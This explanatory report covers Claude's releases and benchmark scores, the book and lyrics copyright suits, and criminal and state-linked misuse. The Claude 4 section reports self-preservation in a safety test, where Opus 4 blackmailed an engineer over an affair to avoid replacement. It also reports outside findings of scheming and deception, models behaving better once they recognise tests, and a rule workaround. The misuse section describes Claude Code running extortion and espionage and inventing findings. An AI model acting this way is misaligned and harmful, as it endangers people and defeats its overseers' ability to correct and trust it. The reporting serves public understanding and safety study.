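# Anthropic's Claude models from 2023 to the 4.5 generation: releases, copyright suits, misuse and politics

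## What are the Claude models, and how did they change from 2023 to the 4.5 generation?

Claude is a family of large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text and are then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Anthropic, a US company that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, released the first Claude in March 2023 and has released new versions every few months since. People use the models through a chat app, and software firms build them into their own products through an API, which lets one program call another. Coding became the models' main selling point. The models also led to copyright suits from authors and music publishers and a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Trump administration, and they attracted criminals and state-linked hackers.

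Claude models are first trained to predict text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the models of spring 2025, lists their training data as public web text up to March 2025, data from third parties and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and text that Anthropic generated itself. Earlier training also used pirated books, which led to the authors' lawsuit. A model trained only to predict text can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. People therefore compare pairs of its answers, and further training on this human feedback makes the better kind more likely. Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022, has the model do much of this work. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it, and Anthropic trains it on the rewrites. The model then ranks pairs of answers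 using similar principles, and these rankings replace human ratings. Some of the principles come from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The method needs far fewer human ratings, but the rankings can only be as good as the model's judgement.

### The releases, and one test to compare them by

Since Claude 3, the models have come in three sizes: Haiku, the smallest and cheapest, then Sonnet, then Opus. Not every generation has had all three. The last column of the table gives Anthropic's reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test.

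| Date | Model | Size | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | Claude 1, Claude Instant | full, light | – |
| 11 July 2023 | Claude 2 | one size | – |
| 21 November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | one size | – |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 (Haiku on 13 March) | Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 22.0% (Opus) |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sonnet | 33.0% |
| 22 October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Sonnet | 49.0% |
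| 22 October 2024 (announced) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Haiku | 40.6% |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Sonnet | 63.7% |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude 4 | Sonnet, Opus | 72.7% (Sonnet) |
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Opus | 74.5% |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet | 77.2% |
| 15 October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Haiku | 73.3% |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus | 80.9% |

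Each task in the benchmark starts from a real bug report or request on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. The projects are all popular open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and a copy of the project from just before the problem was fixed. It has to find the relevant code, change it and try out the change. The grader then runs the tests that came with the original human fix, which are hidden from the model. Some tasks in the first version of the benchmark were impossible without outside information, as Anthropic explained in October 2024, so the Verified version keeps 500 that human reviewers found solvable.

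At that point no model had passed 50%. Thirteen months later one had passed 80%, and the models of 2026 have improved again, so the column is best read as a rough historical record. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that most of the problems would take a human engineer less than an hour and that the risk of contamination is high, meaning that a model's training data may have included the answers. Anthropic also kept changing how it ran the test. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, a compilation of the company's scores, lists changes in the scaffold (the software that prompts the model and runs its commands), the amount of reasoning, the number of trials and the wording of the prompt.

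For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of three of the projects reviewed solutions from four Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5, and they would have rejected many that passed the automatic tests. The rise from 22% to 81% is far too large to be explained by these problems, but a gap of two or three points between neighbours in the table means little.

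### From a request form to Claude Code

Anthropic launched two models in March 2023. *Introducing Claude* (2023) presents Claude as the high-performance version and Claude Instant as the lighter, cheaper and much faster one, the same trade-off that later separated Opus from Haiku. Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo had already tried the system for some months in a closed test. Everyone else still had to request access after the launch, although ETCentric's *Anthropic Takes Claude Chatbot Public After Months of Tests* (2023) treated it as a general release. Claude 2, released in July, was the first model the public could use without requesting access.

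Claude 2.1 followed in November 2023 and doubled the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, to 200,000 tokens, or roughly 500 pages. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, usually a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Anthropic charges developers per million tokens, with a higher price for output than for input.

Anthropic settled on the three sizes with Claude 3 in March 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, did better on Anthropic's tests than Claude 3 Opus, the larger and more expensive model (33% against 22% on the coding test). Over the next two years, new mid-sized models repeatedly overtook the old large ones, and the size names came to indicate relative price more than a fixed level of ability.

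In October 2024 Anthropic upgraded 3.5 Sonnet without changing its name, and its coding score rose from 33% to 49%, the largest single jump in the series. The previous best by any system was 45%. Anthropic used a deliberately simple scaffold with a prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files, and let the model decide its own steps and when to stop. Some successful runs took hundreds of turns. Anthropic announced a new small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same day. Willison (2024) quotes the company's statement that Haiku scored 40.6%, ahead of the original 3.5 Sonnet.

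The October release also included a public test version of "computer use", in which the model interprets what is on a screen, then moves the cursor, clicks and types. This lets it use programs that nobody has adapted for it. Together with the coding results, computer use marked the shift from chatbots to agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line.

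Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, added an extended thinking mode, in which the model spends more time reasoning before it answers. It scored 63.7% on the coding test. Claude Code, which Anthropic previewed at the same time and opened to everyone in May, was more consequential. A developer types a request into a terminal in ordinary English, and the model reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands until the job is done or it gets stuck. Programmers adopted it quickly, and criminals were also using it by that summer.

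### Claude 4, ASL-3 and the blackmail test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025, the first time it had released two models of one generation under different safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy assigns each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), which determines the safeguards the model needs before release. Sonnet 4 was released under ASL-2, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been, and Opus 4 was the first model released under ASL-3.

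Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 because of concerns about weapons, especially biological ones. Opus 4 did substantially better than earlier models on tasks about acquiring a virus, and experts who probed it for dangerous help found its behaviour more worrying. Several outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold at which its policy requires ASL-3, but it could not rule that out, so it chose the stricter level as a precaution. It did rule out a need for ASL-4. Sonnet 4 had improved too little in these areas to raise the question of ASL-3.

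ASL-3 meant tighter security controls and, for users, filters called classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material. The new safeguards blocked every harmful answer when Anthropic re-ran its biology-related prompts. The decision to apply ASL-3 was cautious by most standards, but Anthropic made it internally. One team ran the tests, another criticised the report, and the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

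Most people remember the same system card for its blackmail test. Anthropic's testers had Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails, which implied that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. They also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing its values. Earlier Claude models also made such threats, but less often.

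The 84% rate comes from a scenario in which the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred them, such as emailing pleas to the people who would decide. Anthropic designed the scenario to bring out blackmail, so the rate doesn't estimate how often it would happen in a real office. The result does show that the model could still resort to blackmail under enough pressure, despite the training described above.

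Apollo Research, an outside group that Anthropic hired, tested an early version of Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived at such high rates. Anthropic blamed most of this on the model's excessive readiness to follow harmful instructions, a flaw it later fixed. It had no results from the same tests on the finished model, and based its reassurance on similar scenarios of its own.

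Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, was a modest update. Anthropic's safety policy calls for new tests when a model is "notably more capable", which includes a fourfold rise in effective computing power, or when six months' worth of further tuning has accumulated. According to the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the model met neither condition, and the company ran only voluntary checks.

### The 4.5 generation

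Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, the first model of the new generation, on 29 September 2025. It kept the old Sonnet price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Anthropic aimed it at coding and long-running agents. Fortune's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software* (2025) reported the company's figure of 30 hours of autonomous work on a single application, compared with seven hours for Opus 4 four months earlier. The model also scored higher on the coding test than Opus 4.1, at a fifth of the price.

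Such scores depend on how the test is run. The fine print of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* reports that the headline 77.2% is an average over ten trials, with an added line in the prompt that told the model to use its tools as much as possible, "ideally more than 100 times", and to write its own tests first. When Anthropic let the model make several attempts at each problem and picked the most promising one, the score rose to 82.0%. That 4.8-point gain is larger than the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 on the same test.

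Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3. The ASL-3 classifiers sometimes stopped harmless conversations, and Anthropic let users continue those with Sonnet 4, the less risky model. It reported that it had cut these false alarms by a factor of ten since it first described the classifiers.

The company also called Sonnet 4.5 its "most aligned" frontier model yet, meaning that its behaviour best matched what its makers intended. According to the Sonnet 4.5 system card, however, the model recognised many of the test scenarios as tests and generally behaved unusually well once it had. Claude 3 had drawn attention in 2024 for something similar. If a model can tell a staged company from a real one, its good behaviour in the staged one is weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real one. A more capable model might, for example, recognise the blackmail scenario as staged. Anthropic's assessment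 did include, for the first time, techniques from mechanistic interpretability, which examine a model's inner workings and so depend less on its answers.

Haiku 4.5 followed on 15 October, priced at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* says it codes about as well as Sonnet 4, the leading model five months earlier, at a third of the cost and more than twice the speed. It was meant for work that needs quick responses, such as chat assistants, customer service and pair programming. Sonnet 4.5 could also break a problem into steps and assign them to several copies of Haiku 4.5 running at once. Anthropic judged that Haiku 4.5 posed only limited weapons risks and released it under ASL-2.

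Opus 4.5, the last of the 4.5 models, came out on 24 November. Neowin's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.5* gives its coding score as 80.9%, and eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.5 Sets New Bar for Coding AI* calls it the first model to score above 80%. Anthropic meant it for the hardest coding and agent work, and also for research, slides and spreadsheets. A new effort setting let developers choose how much work the model put into a problem. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, at medium effort it matched Sonnet 4.5's best coding score with 76% fewer output tokens.

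The announcement also reported that Opus 4.5, using several parallel attempts, beat every human who had ever taken the difficult two-hour exam Anthropic gives applicants for performance engineering jobs. In another test, the model played an airline agent whose customer wanted to change a basic economy booking. The rules forbade this, so the expected answer was a refusal. Opus 4.5 found that the rules allowed an upgrade to a better cabin, where bookings could be changed. The benchmark counted this as a failure. Anthropic was pleased with the solution but conceded that, in other contexts, clever ways around a rule are what its safety tests are meant to detect.

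The price of Opus 4.5 was arguably the bigger news. It cost $5 and $25 per million input and output tokens, down from $15 and $75 for earlier Opus models. Small models had become more expensive. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* that Claude 3 Haiku had sold for $0.25 and $1.25, a quarter of the new model's price. The largest model cost sixty times as much as the smallest in the Claude 3 generation but only five times as much in the 4.5 generation, so developers had far less reason to settle for the weaker one.

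### The successors of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in February, Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 4.8 in May. In April it also gave selected organisations a preview of Mythos, a model above Opus that it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding security holes. In June it released a version to the public as Fable 5, the first "Mythos-class" model on open sale, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). A US government directive took it off the market within days, and access returned in July. Opus 5 then came close to Fable 5's performance at half the token price, according to company claims reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*. A 5.5 family, including a Haiku model, followed. On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and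 Mythos 5.2, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable has strong limits on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while Mythos lacks those limits and is available only to authorised organisations, as Gangwar explained in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026). Both have token prices of $8 and $40. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that before the release they turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. This took 30 hours, about as long as Sonnet 4.5 had spent building one application the year before.

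## Did Anthropic break copyright law by training Claude on books and song lyrics?

A federal judge ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic could legally train Claude on copyrighted books but had no right to build a library of pirated ones. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. No judge had decided the question for song lyrics by early December 2026. The music publishers also allege that Claude gives its users copies of the protected text, a claim the book authors never made.

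Both disputes depend on fair use, the US defence that allows some copying without permission. Under the Copyright Act, judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. Commercial uses are harder to defend than educational ones, and novels get more protection than factual works. Under the first factor, judges also ask whether a use is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work and doesn't simply replace it. The defendant has to prove fair use separately for each use of a work, a requirement that cost Anthropic a great deal of money.

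### The books

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. Anthropic asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on facts that neither side disputes. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted part of that request on 23 June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*.

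Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded a pirated collection of 196,640 books called Books3 in early 2021. That June he took at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 the company took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Both are shadow libraries (websites that offer pirated books), and Alsup found that Anthropic knew this. The company could have bought the books but preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog".

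Anthropic later became uneasy about training on pirated books but kept them. In 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, who sent an email or two to large publishers about licences and let the conversations lapse. His team instead bought millions of print books, many second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

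Anthropic argued that all of this copying had a single purpose, training, and that the court should judge it as a whole. Alsup disagreed and ruled on each activity separately.

Anthropic copied selected books into a training set, cleaned them, converted them into tokens and copied the tokens many more times during training. The authors said the finished models had memorised their books, and Judge Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that this was true. He still called the use "exceedingly transformative", because the models learned from the books how to write new text. He reasoned that people also read books, remember them and write differently as a result, and that nobody thinks they should pay each time. He also gave weight to the software around Claude that stopped infringing text from reaching users. The authors didn't claim that any had reached users, and he said they would have a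 different case if it ever did.

Alsup thought the authors had a stronger point when they said Anthropic could have trained on other books, or on none, and he accepted that this was true. But the copying only had to be reasonably necessary, and because a model needs billions of words, he found using any one book about as reasonable as using another. His ruling protected the training copies even where Anthropic had made them from pirated files.

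Anthropic also won on scanning, although the court didn't adopt its argument that scanning was a step in training. Alsup ruled on narrower grounds: the company had paid for the books, each scan replaced a paper copy that it destroyed, and it gave the scans to nobody outside. He accepted saving shelf space and making the text searchable as a good enough purpose. The authors might have been able to charge more for digital copies, but copyright doesn't entitle them to a separate price for each format.

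Anthropic held over seven million pirated copies of books and meant to keep them "forever", including books it had decided never to train on. Judge Alsup treated this general-purpose library as a separate use from training, and found that each pirated copy replaced a sale. Anthropic later bought some of the same titles, which might lower the damages but could not undo the infringement. Alsup also doubted that anyone could justify pirating a book that was for sale, even to train on it immediately and then delete it, but he didn't need to decide that question, so it remains open.

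| Factor | Training | Scanning bought books | Pirated library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | for Anthropic | for Anthropic | against |
| Nature of the work | against | slightly against | against |
| Amount copied | for Anthropic | for Anthropic | against |
| Effect on the market | for Anthropic | neutral | against |
| Result | fair use | fair use | not fair use |

### Two judges on market harm

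The effect of training on the market is the least settled entry in the table. The authors predicted that models like Claude would produce an explosion of books competing with theirs. Alsup assumed they were right and said it made no difference. He wrote that one could make the same complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well, and that copyright doesn't protect authors from competition. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, objected in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* that he had "glossed over" the most important factor.

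Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge of the same court, raised a similar objection in his ruling in Kadrey v. Meta, in which thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. He thought the comparison to schoolchildren was a bad one because a single person with a language model can produce countless competing works in very little time. He called the resulting harm "market dilution", which can occur even if no output copies a book. Large numbers of cheap novels in the same genre can reduce a novelist's sales, and with them the incentive to write that copyright is meant to protect. Chhabria expected this argument to defeat fair use in many cases.

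Meta still won, because the authors had barely raised dilution and had no meaningful evidence of it. Both judges also agreed that lost fees for training licences don't count as market harm, since authors could demand those fees only if training needed permission.

Chhabria has the stronger argument about schoolchildren. The fourth factor concerns effects on a market, and the number of competing books surely matters to those effects. But his theory is much harder to use in practice, because a plaintiff has to show that AI-written books have displaced sales of particular works, or probably will. Neither ruling binds any other judge, including the one now deciding the lyrics case.

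### Why Anthropic settled after winning on training

Under Alsup's order, the pirated library and the damages for it would still go to trial. In July 2025 he let the three authors represent a class of copyright owners, which expanded the case from a handful of books to hundreds of thousands.

The final class list has 482,460 works, far fewer than seven million, partly because many of the files were duplicates. Anthropic had five copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd*, for example. The class covers books from LibGen and PiLiMi, but not Books3. Each book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and its owner had to have registered the copyright within five years of publication. Registration also had to come either before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication.

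US law lets a copyright owner claim statutory damages, an amount per work that requires no proof of actual loss. The usual minimum is $750, and the maximum for wilful infringement is $150,000. For the whole list, that gives a range of about $362 million to $72 billion:

- 482,460 × $750 ≈ $362 million
- 482,460 × $150,000 ≈ $72.4 billion

Alsup's order put Anthropic's annual revenue at over $1 billion. A jury would probably have awarded far less than the maximum damages, but even a tenth of the maximum would have been seven times that revenue. The jury would also have seen Anthropic's emails, which made it hard to argue that the piracy was an innocent mistake. Winning on training did little to limit the damages, because they depended on how many works Anthropic had pirated, regardless of how it used them afterwards.

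The two sides signed an outline agreement in August 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 a work, which is roughly four times the statutory minimum and 2% of the maximum. The authors had reason to accept because Anthropic had already asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to review the class certification. If Anthropic had won, most owners would have had to sue on their own. Even a huge verdict would have led to years of appeals, and some courts have questioned whether very large statutory awards to a class are constitutional.

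The settlement also meant that no appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling on training. It remains the opinion of one trial judge.

### Terms, approval and payment

Class members gave up their claims over past copying of the listed works, including downloading and training. They kept any claims about Claude's outputs and about anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Owners of books not on the list gave up no claims. Anthropic must destroy the LibGen and PiLiMi files, subject to legal duties to preserve evidence, but it can keep its models.

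Anthropic also stated in the agreement that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Alsup had found that the company trained models on portions of both. Both can be true if those models were never released commercially. Given this, the $3,000 figure is better understood as a discounted penalty for piracy, and the press coverage that treats it as the going rate for training data is misleading.

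Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, gave final approval on 20 July 2026 in the same court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). By April, owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works, an exceptionally high rate for a class action. Only 350 owners had validly opted out in time, covering 1,802 works. The court received 54 objections or comments, and she overruled all the objections. Many objectors wanted more money, and others asked her to add their books to the list or make Anthropic delete its models. She answered that the amount was reasonable given the risk of losing everything at trial, and that owners of unlisted books could still sue.

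She awarded the lawyers $101,561,111, which was 3.75 times their normal billing and nearly 6.8% of the fund. They had first asked for $300 million and later for $187.5 million, which she considered a windfall for the hours they had worked. The three lead plaintiffs got $15,000 each instead of the $50,000 they had requested.

The first payments went out in the week of 23 November. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reported that authors were receiving $2,203.56 per work and that the novelist Courtney Milan had confirmed her payment. The first round covered nearly 450,000 works whose owners agreed on how to divide the money. Self-published authors keep the full amount, while traditionally published authors split it evenly with their publisher by default.

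This instalment is about 70% of the total, which implies a final award of around $3,150 per work. Even after legal fees, that is slightly more than $1.5 billion divided by the number of works on the full list, presumably because some works went unclaimed and the fund earned interest. The rest depends on a last deposit of $450 million plus interest. Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November triggered a 30-day deadline for that deposit, so it is due around 19 December.

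Some authors will wait longer because publishers dispute their share, especially for out-of-print books. Wizards of the Coast, which publishes Dungeons & Dragons, is instead passing its award on to the writers, even though it owned about 400 of the listed books outright and could have kept all the money, according to Entangled Text's *Wizards of the Coast passes its Anthropic settlement share* (2026). That same week, another group of authors sued six AI companies, including Anthropic, over the same pirate libraries.

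### Song lyrics and what Claude outputs

Concord, Universal and ABKCO, three music publishers, sued Anthropic in October 2023 over the lyrics to about 500 songs. They objected both to the training and to Claude's reproduction of lyrics in its answers. Claude would supply a song's lyrics on request, and sometimes when the user hadn't asked for them. When someone asked for a song about the death of Buddy Holly, it produced lines from Don McLean's "American Pie". Alsup assumed in his reasoning about books that no such copied text reached users.

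In January 2025 Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement between the publishers and Anthropic that settled part of the dispute. Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to keep the filters that stop Claude from reproducing lyrics and to apply them to new models. The publishers also wanted an injunction to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics while the case continued. Lee refused in March 2025 because they had not shown harm that money couldn't repair and their request covered a vague and growing number of songs. She did not yet decide whether the training was fair use.

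In October 2025 she let the publishers pursue claims of secondary infringement, which hold a company liable for its users' copying. Contributory infringement requires that the company knew about the copying and contributed to it. Vicarious infringement requires that the company profited from copying it could have stopped. The publishers argued that the guardrails were evidence that Anthropic knew what users were asking for.

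They dropped both claims six months later. By then each side had asked Lee to decide the main questions without a trial. The publishers asked first, in March 2026, in a filing that covered 499 songs. As PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases, explained in *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), they wanted her to rule that both the training and the outputs infringed their copyrights and that neither was fair use.

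Anthropic's reply, summarised in PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), relies heavily on the Alsup and Chhabria rulings. The company says that it collected the lyrics as part of a great deal of web text and that training on them was transformative. It also disputes market dilution by quoting Universal's statement to investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue". The statement is awkward for Universal because Chhabria found that evidence of dilution was missing in the Meta case.

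On outputs, Anthropic argues that the person who types the prompt makes the copy, and that the publishers' own agents wrote many of the prompts. The dropped claims make this argument more useful to Anthropic, because if Lee agrees that users are the infringers, the publishers no longer have a claim that would hold Anthropic responsible for the users' infringement.

The publishers argued in August that Anthropic had undermined itself by saying it had no particular need for their lyrics, because copying without need can't be fair use, as PayAuthors reported in *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). Alsup rejected much the same argument about books. Unlike the book authors, the publishers can add that Claude's lyric outputs show why Anthropic wanted the lyrics. A model that supplies a song's words to someone who wants to read them does the same job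 as a licensed lyrics site, which is difficult to call transformative.

In a smaller claim, the publishers say that Anthropic removed copyright management information, the credits that identify a song's writers and owners. US law forbids this in some circumstances. Anthropic says the publishers have not shown that it removed any. Its position improved in September, when the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of similar claims about an AI coding model in Doe v. GitHub.

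Lee held a daylong hearing on 21 October 2026. She seemed open to the view that training on lyrics is fair use, and said the same might be true of "mash-up" lyrics that Claude generates, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a second hearing on 30 October, however, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute, Law360 reported in *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

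Her questions suggest that she may treat training, mash-ups and close copies of lyrics separately, much as Alsup did with different kinds of book copying. Anthropic could then win on training and still lose on some outputs. But judges often challenge arguments they later accept, so the hearings are weak evidence of how she will rule.

### The second suit over lyrics

The publishers learned from Alsup's rulings that Anthropic had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to download pirated books. They tried to add this to their first case, but Lee refused in October 2025 (PayAuthors, *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims*, 2026). In January 2026 they filed a separate suit against Anthropic and Amodei. It covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks $3 billion, which equals the maximum of $150,000 per work for 20,000 works.

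A federal judge in California dismissed this suit on 4 November 2026 but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, Law360 reported in *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. The dismissal doesn't decide the older case. Sony Music and Warner Chappell have also sued Anthropic, according to Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft*. BMG has sued too, and PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026) lists the next hearing in that case for 24 February 2027.

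## How have criminals and state-linked hackers used Claude, and how far can Anthropic's reports be trusted?

Most public knowledge of how criminals and spies use Claude comes from Anthropic's reports on its own service. Outsiders therefore have much less evidence than judges had in the copyright suits, where they could read Anthropic's internal emails. The reports are good evidence that hackers now hand much of their work to the model, but weaker evidence of who the hackers were, how well the model did and how common such attacks are.

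A threat intelligence report is a security team's account of an attack and the people behind it. It usually includes indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of their computers. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that other organisations can search their own systems for these traces to find out whether the same group has attacked them.

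Security firms mostly write such reports from evidence on victims' networks. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team can instead see what users ask of Claude and what Claude does in reply, sometimes while an attack is still being prepared. It can't directly see the victims' networks or what attackers do with other software. Anthropic wrote in its August and November 2025 reports that its cases probably reflect how people misuse all the leading models. That is plausible, but Anthropic can't see its rivals' users.

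### Extortion, job fraud and ransomware

The main case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) concerns a cybercriminal it calls GTG-2002. (GTG stands for "generative threat group", Anthropic's term for people it has caught abusing AI.) The criminal used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from organisations, then threatened to publish it unless they paid. Anthropic counted at least 17 potential victims within about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The stolen data included social security numbers, patient records and defence documents under US export controls.

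The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic writes elsewhere in the report that some demands exceeded $500,000. It doesn't say whether anyone paid.

The human set the goals and gave Claude standing instructions on how to work. Claude looked for vulnerable organisations, helped with the break-ins and sorted the stolen files. It also used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Security researchers use the term "vibe hacking" for this way of working, in which the operator says roughly what he wants and leaves the details to the model.

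Anthropic has described the human role in its August case in two ways. In August, it wrote that Claude had made "both tactical and strategic decisions". In November, when reporting a more autonomous case, it described the humans in the August case as "very much in the loop directing operations". The two descriptions don't strictly contradict each other, but the first gives a stronger impression that Claude acted alone. Outsiders can't determine how much the humans did from the ransom notes and plans printed in the August report, because these are simulated examples.

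Anthropic also described North Korean operatives who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences. Their wages were meant to fund the country's weapons programmes. They seemed unable to do basic technical work or write professional messages without Claude. Another user sold other criminals AI-generated ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In both cases Claude apparently made up for skills the users lacked, and this kind of misuse may be easier to copy than the break-ins at 17 organisations.

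### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, concerns a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The extortionist GTG-2002 is a separate case, despite the similar code. In 2026 Anthropic wrote GTG-1002 as GTG-10002, apparently because it had moved to five-digit codes.

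Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, and spent the next ten days banning accounts and notifying victims. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* wrongly said in its opening that Anthropic's research described breaches at 30 or more organisations.

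Human operators chose the targets and built the software that ran many copies of Claude Code at once. Claude then surveyed the targets, looked for weaknesses, broke in where it could and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The operators stepped in perhaps four to six times in each hacking campaign, for example to approve a break-in or decide which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

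Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. That December, Logan Graham, head of the company's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, gave Congress a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator (hearing record, House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

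Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors are presumably also a problem for Anthropic's investigators, who learn about an attack largely from Claude's output. The investigators said they had validated the handful of successful intrusions but did not explain how.

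### Missing indicators and the case against China

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise with the November report and named no victims. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it contained nothing defenders could act on. He had also found the August report odd, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), and other critics called the November one "made up".

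Jacob Klein, who leads the Threat Intelligence team, told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. A hospital or chemical company without an agreement still couldn't check whether the group had attacked it. Anthropic could clearly have published more. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* pointed out that the security firm Volexity had released indicators a month earlier, in its own report on a China-linked group that it believed was using language models.

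Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but its report did not explain why. Klein and Graham later said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched Beijing's known interests. They also said the operators worked Chinese office hours, with lunch breaks, and took off weekends and a Chinese public holiday.

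The operators' office hours and holidays are decent evidence that they were in China, but little evidence of who employed them, since private contractors keep office hours too. The case for state sponsorship depends mainly on the targets and the infrastructure, and Anthropic has not published the technical details of the infrastructure. Klein said there was further evidence that he couldn't disclose.

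Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model over a private one of their own. She suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. Graham thought they chose an American model because American models were the best available. That seems more likely, because the group went to considerable trouble to hide from Anthropic.

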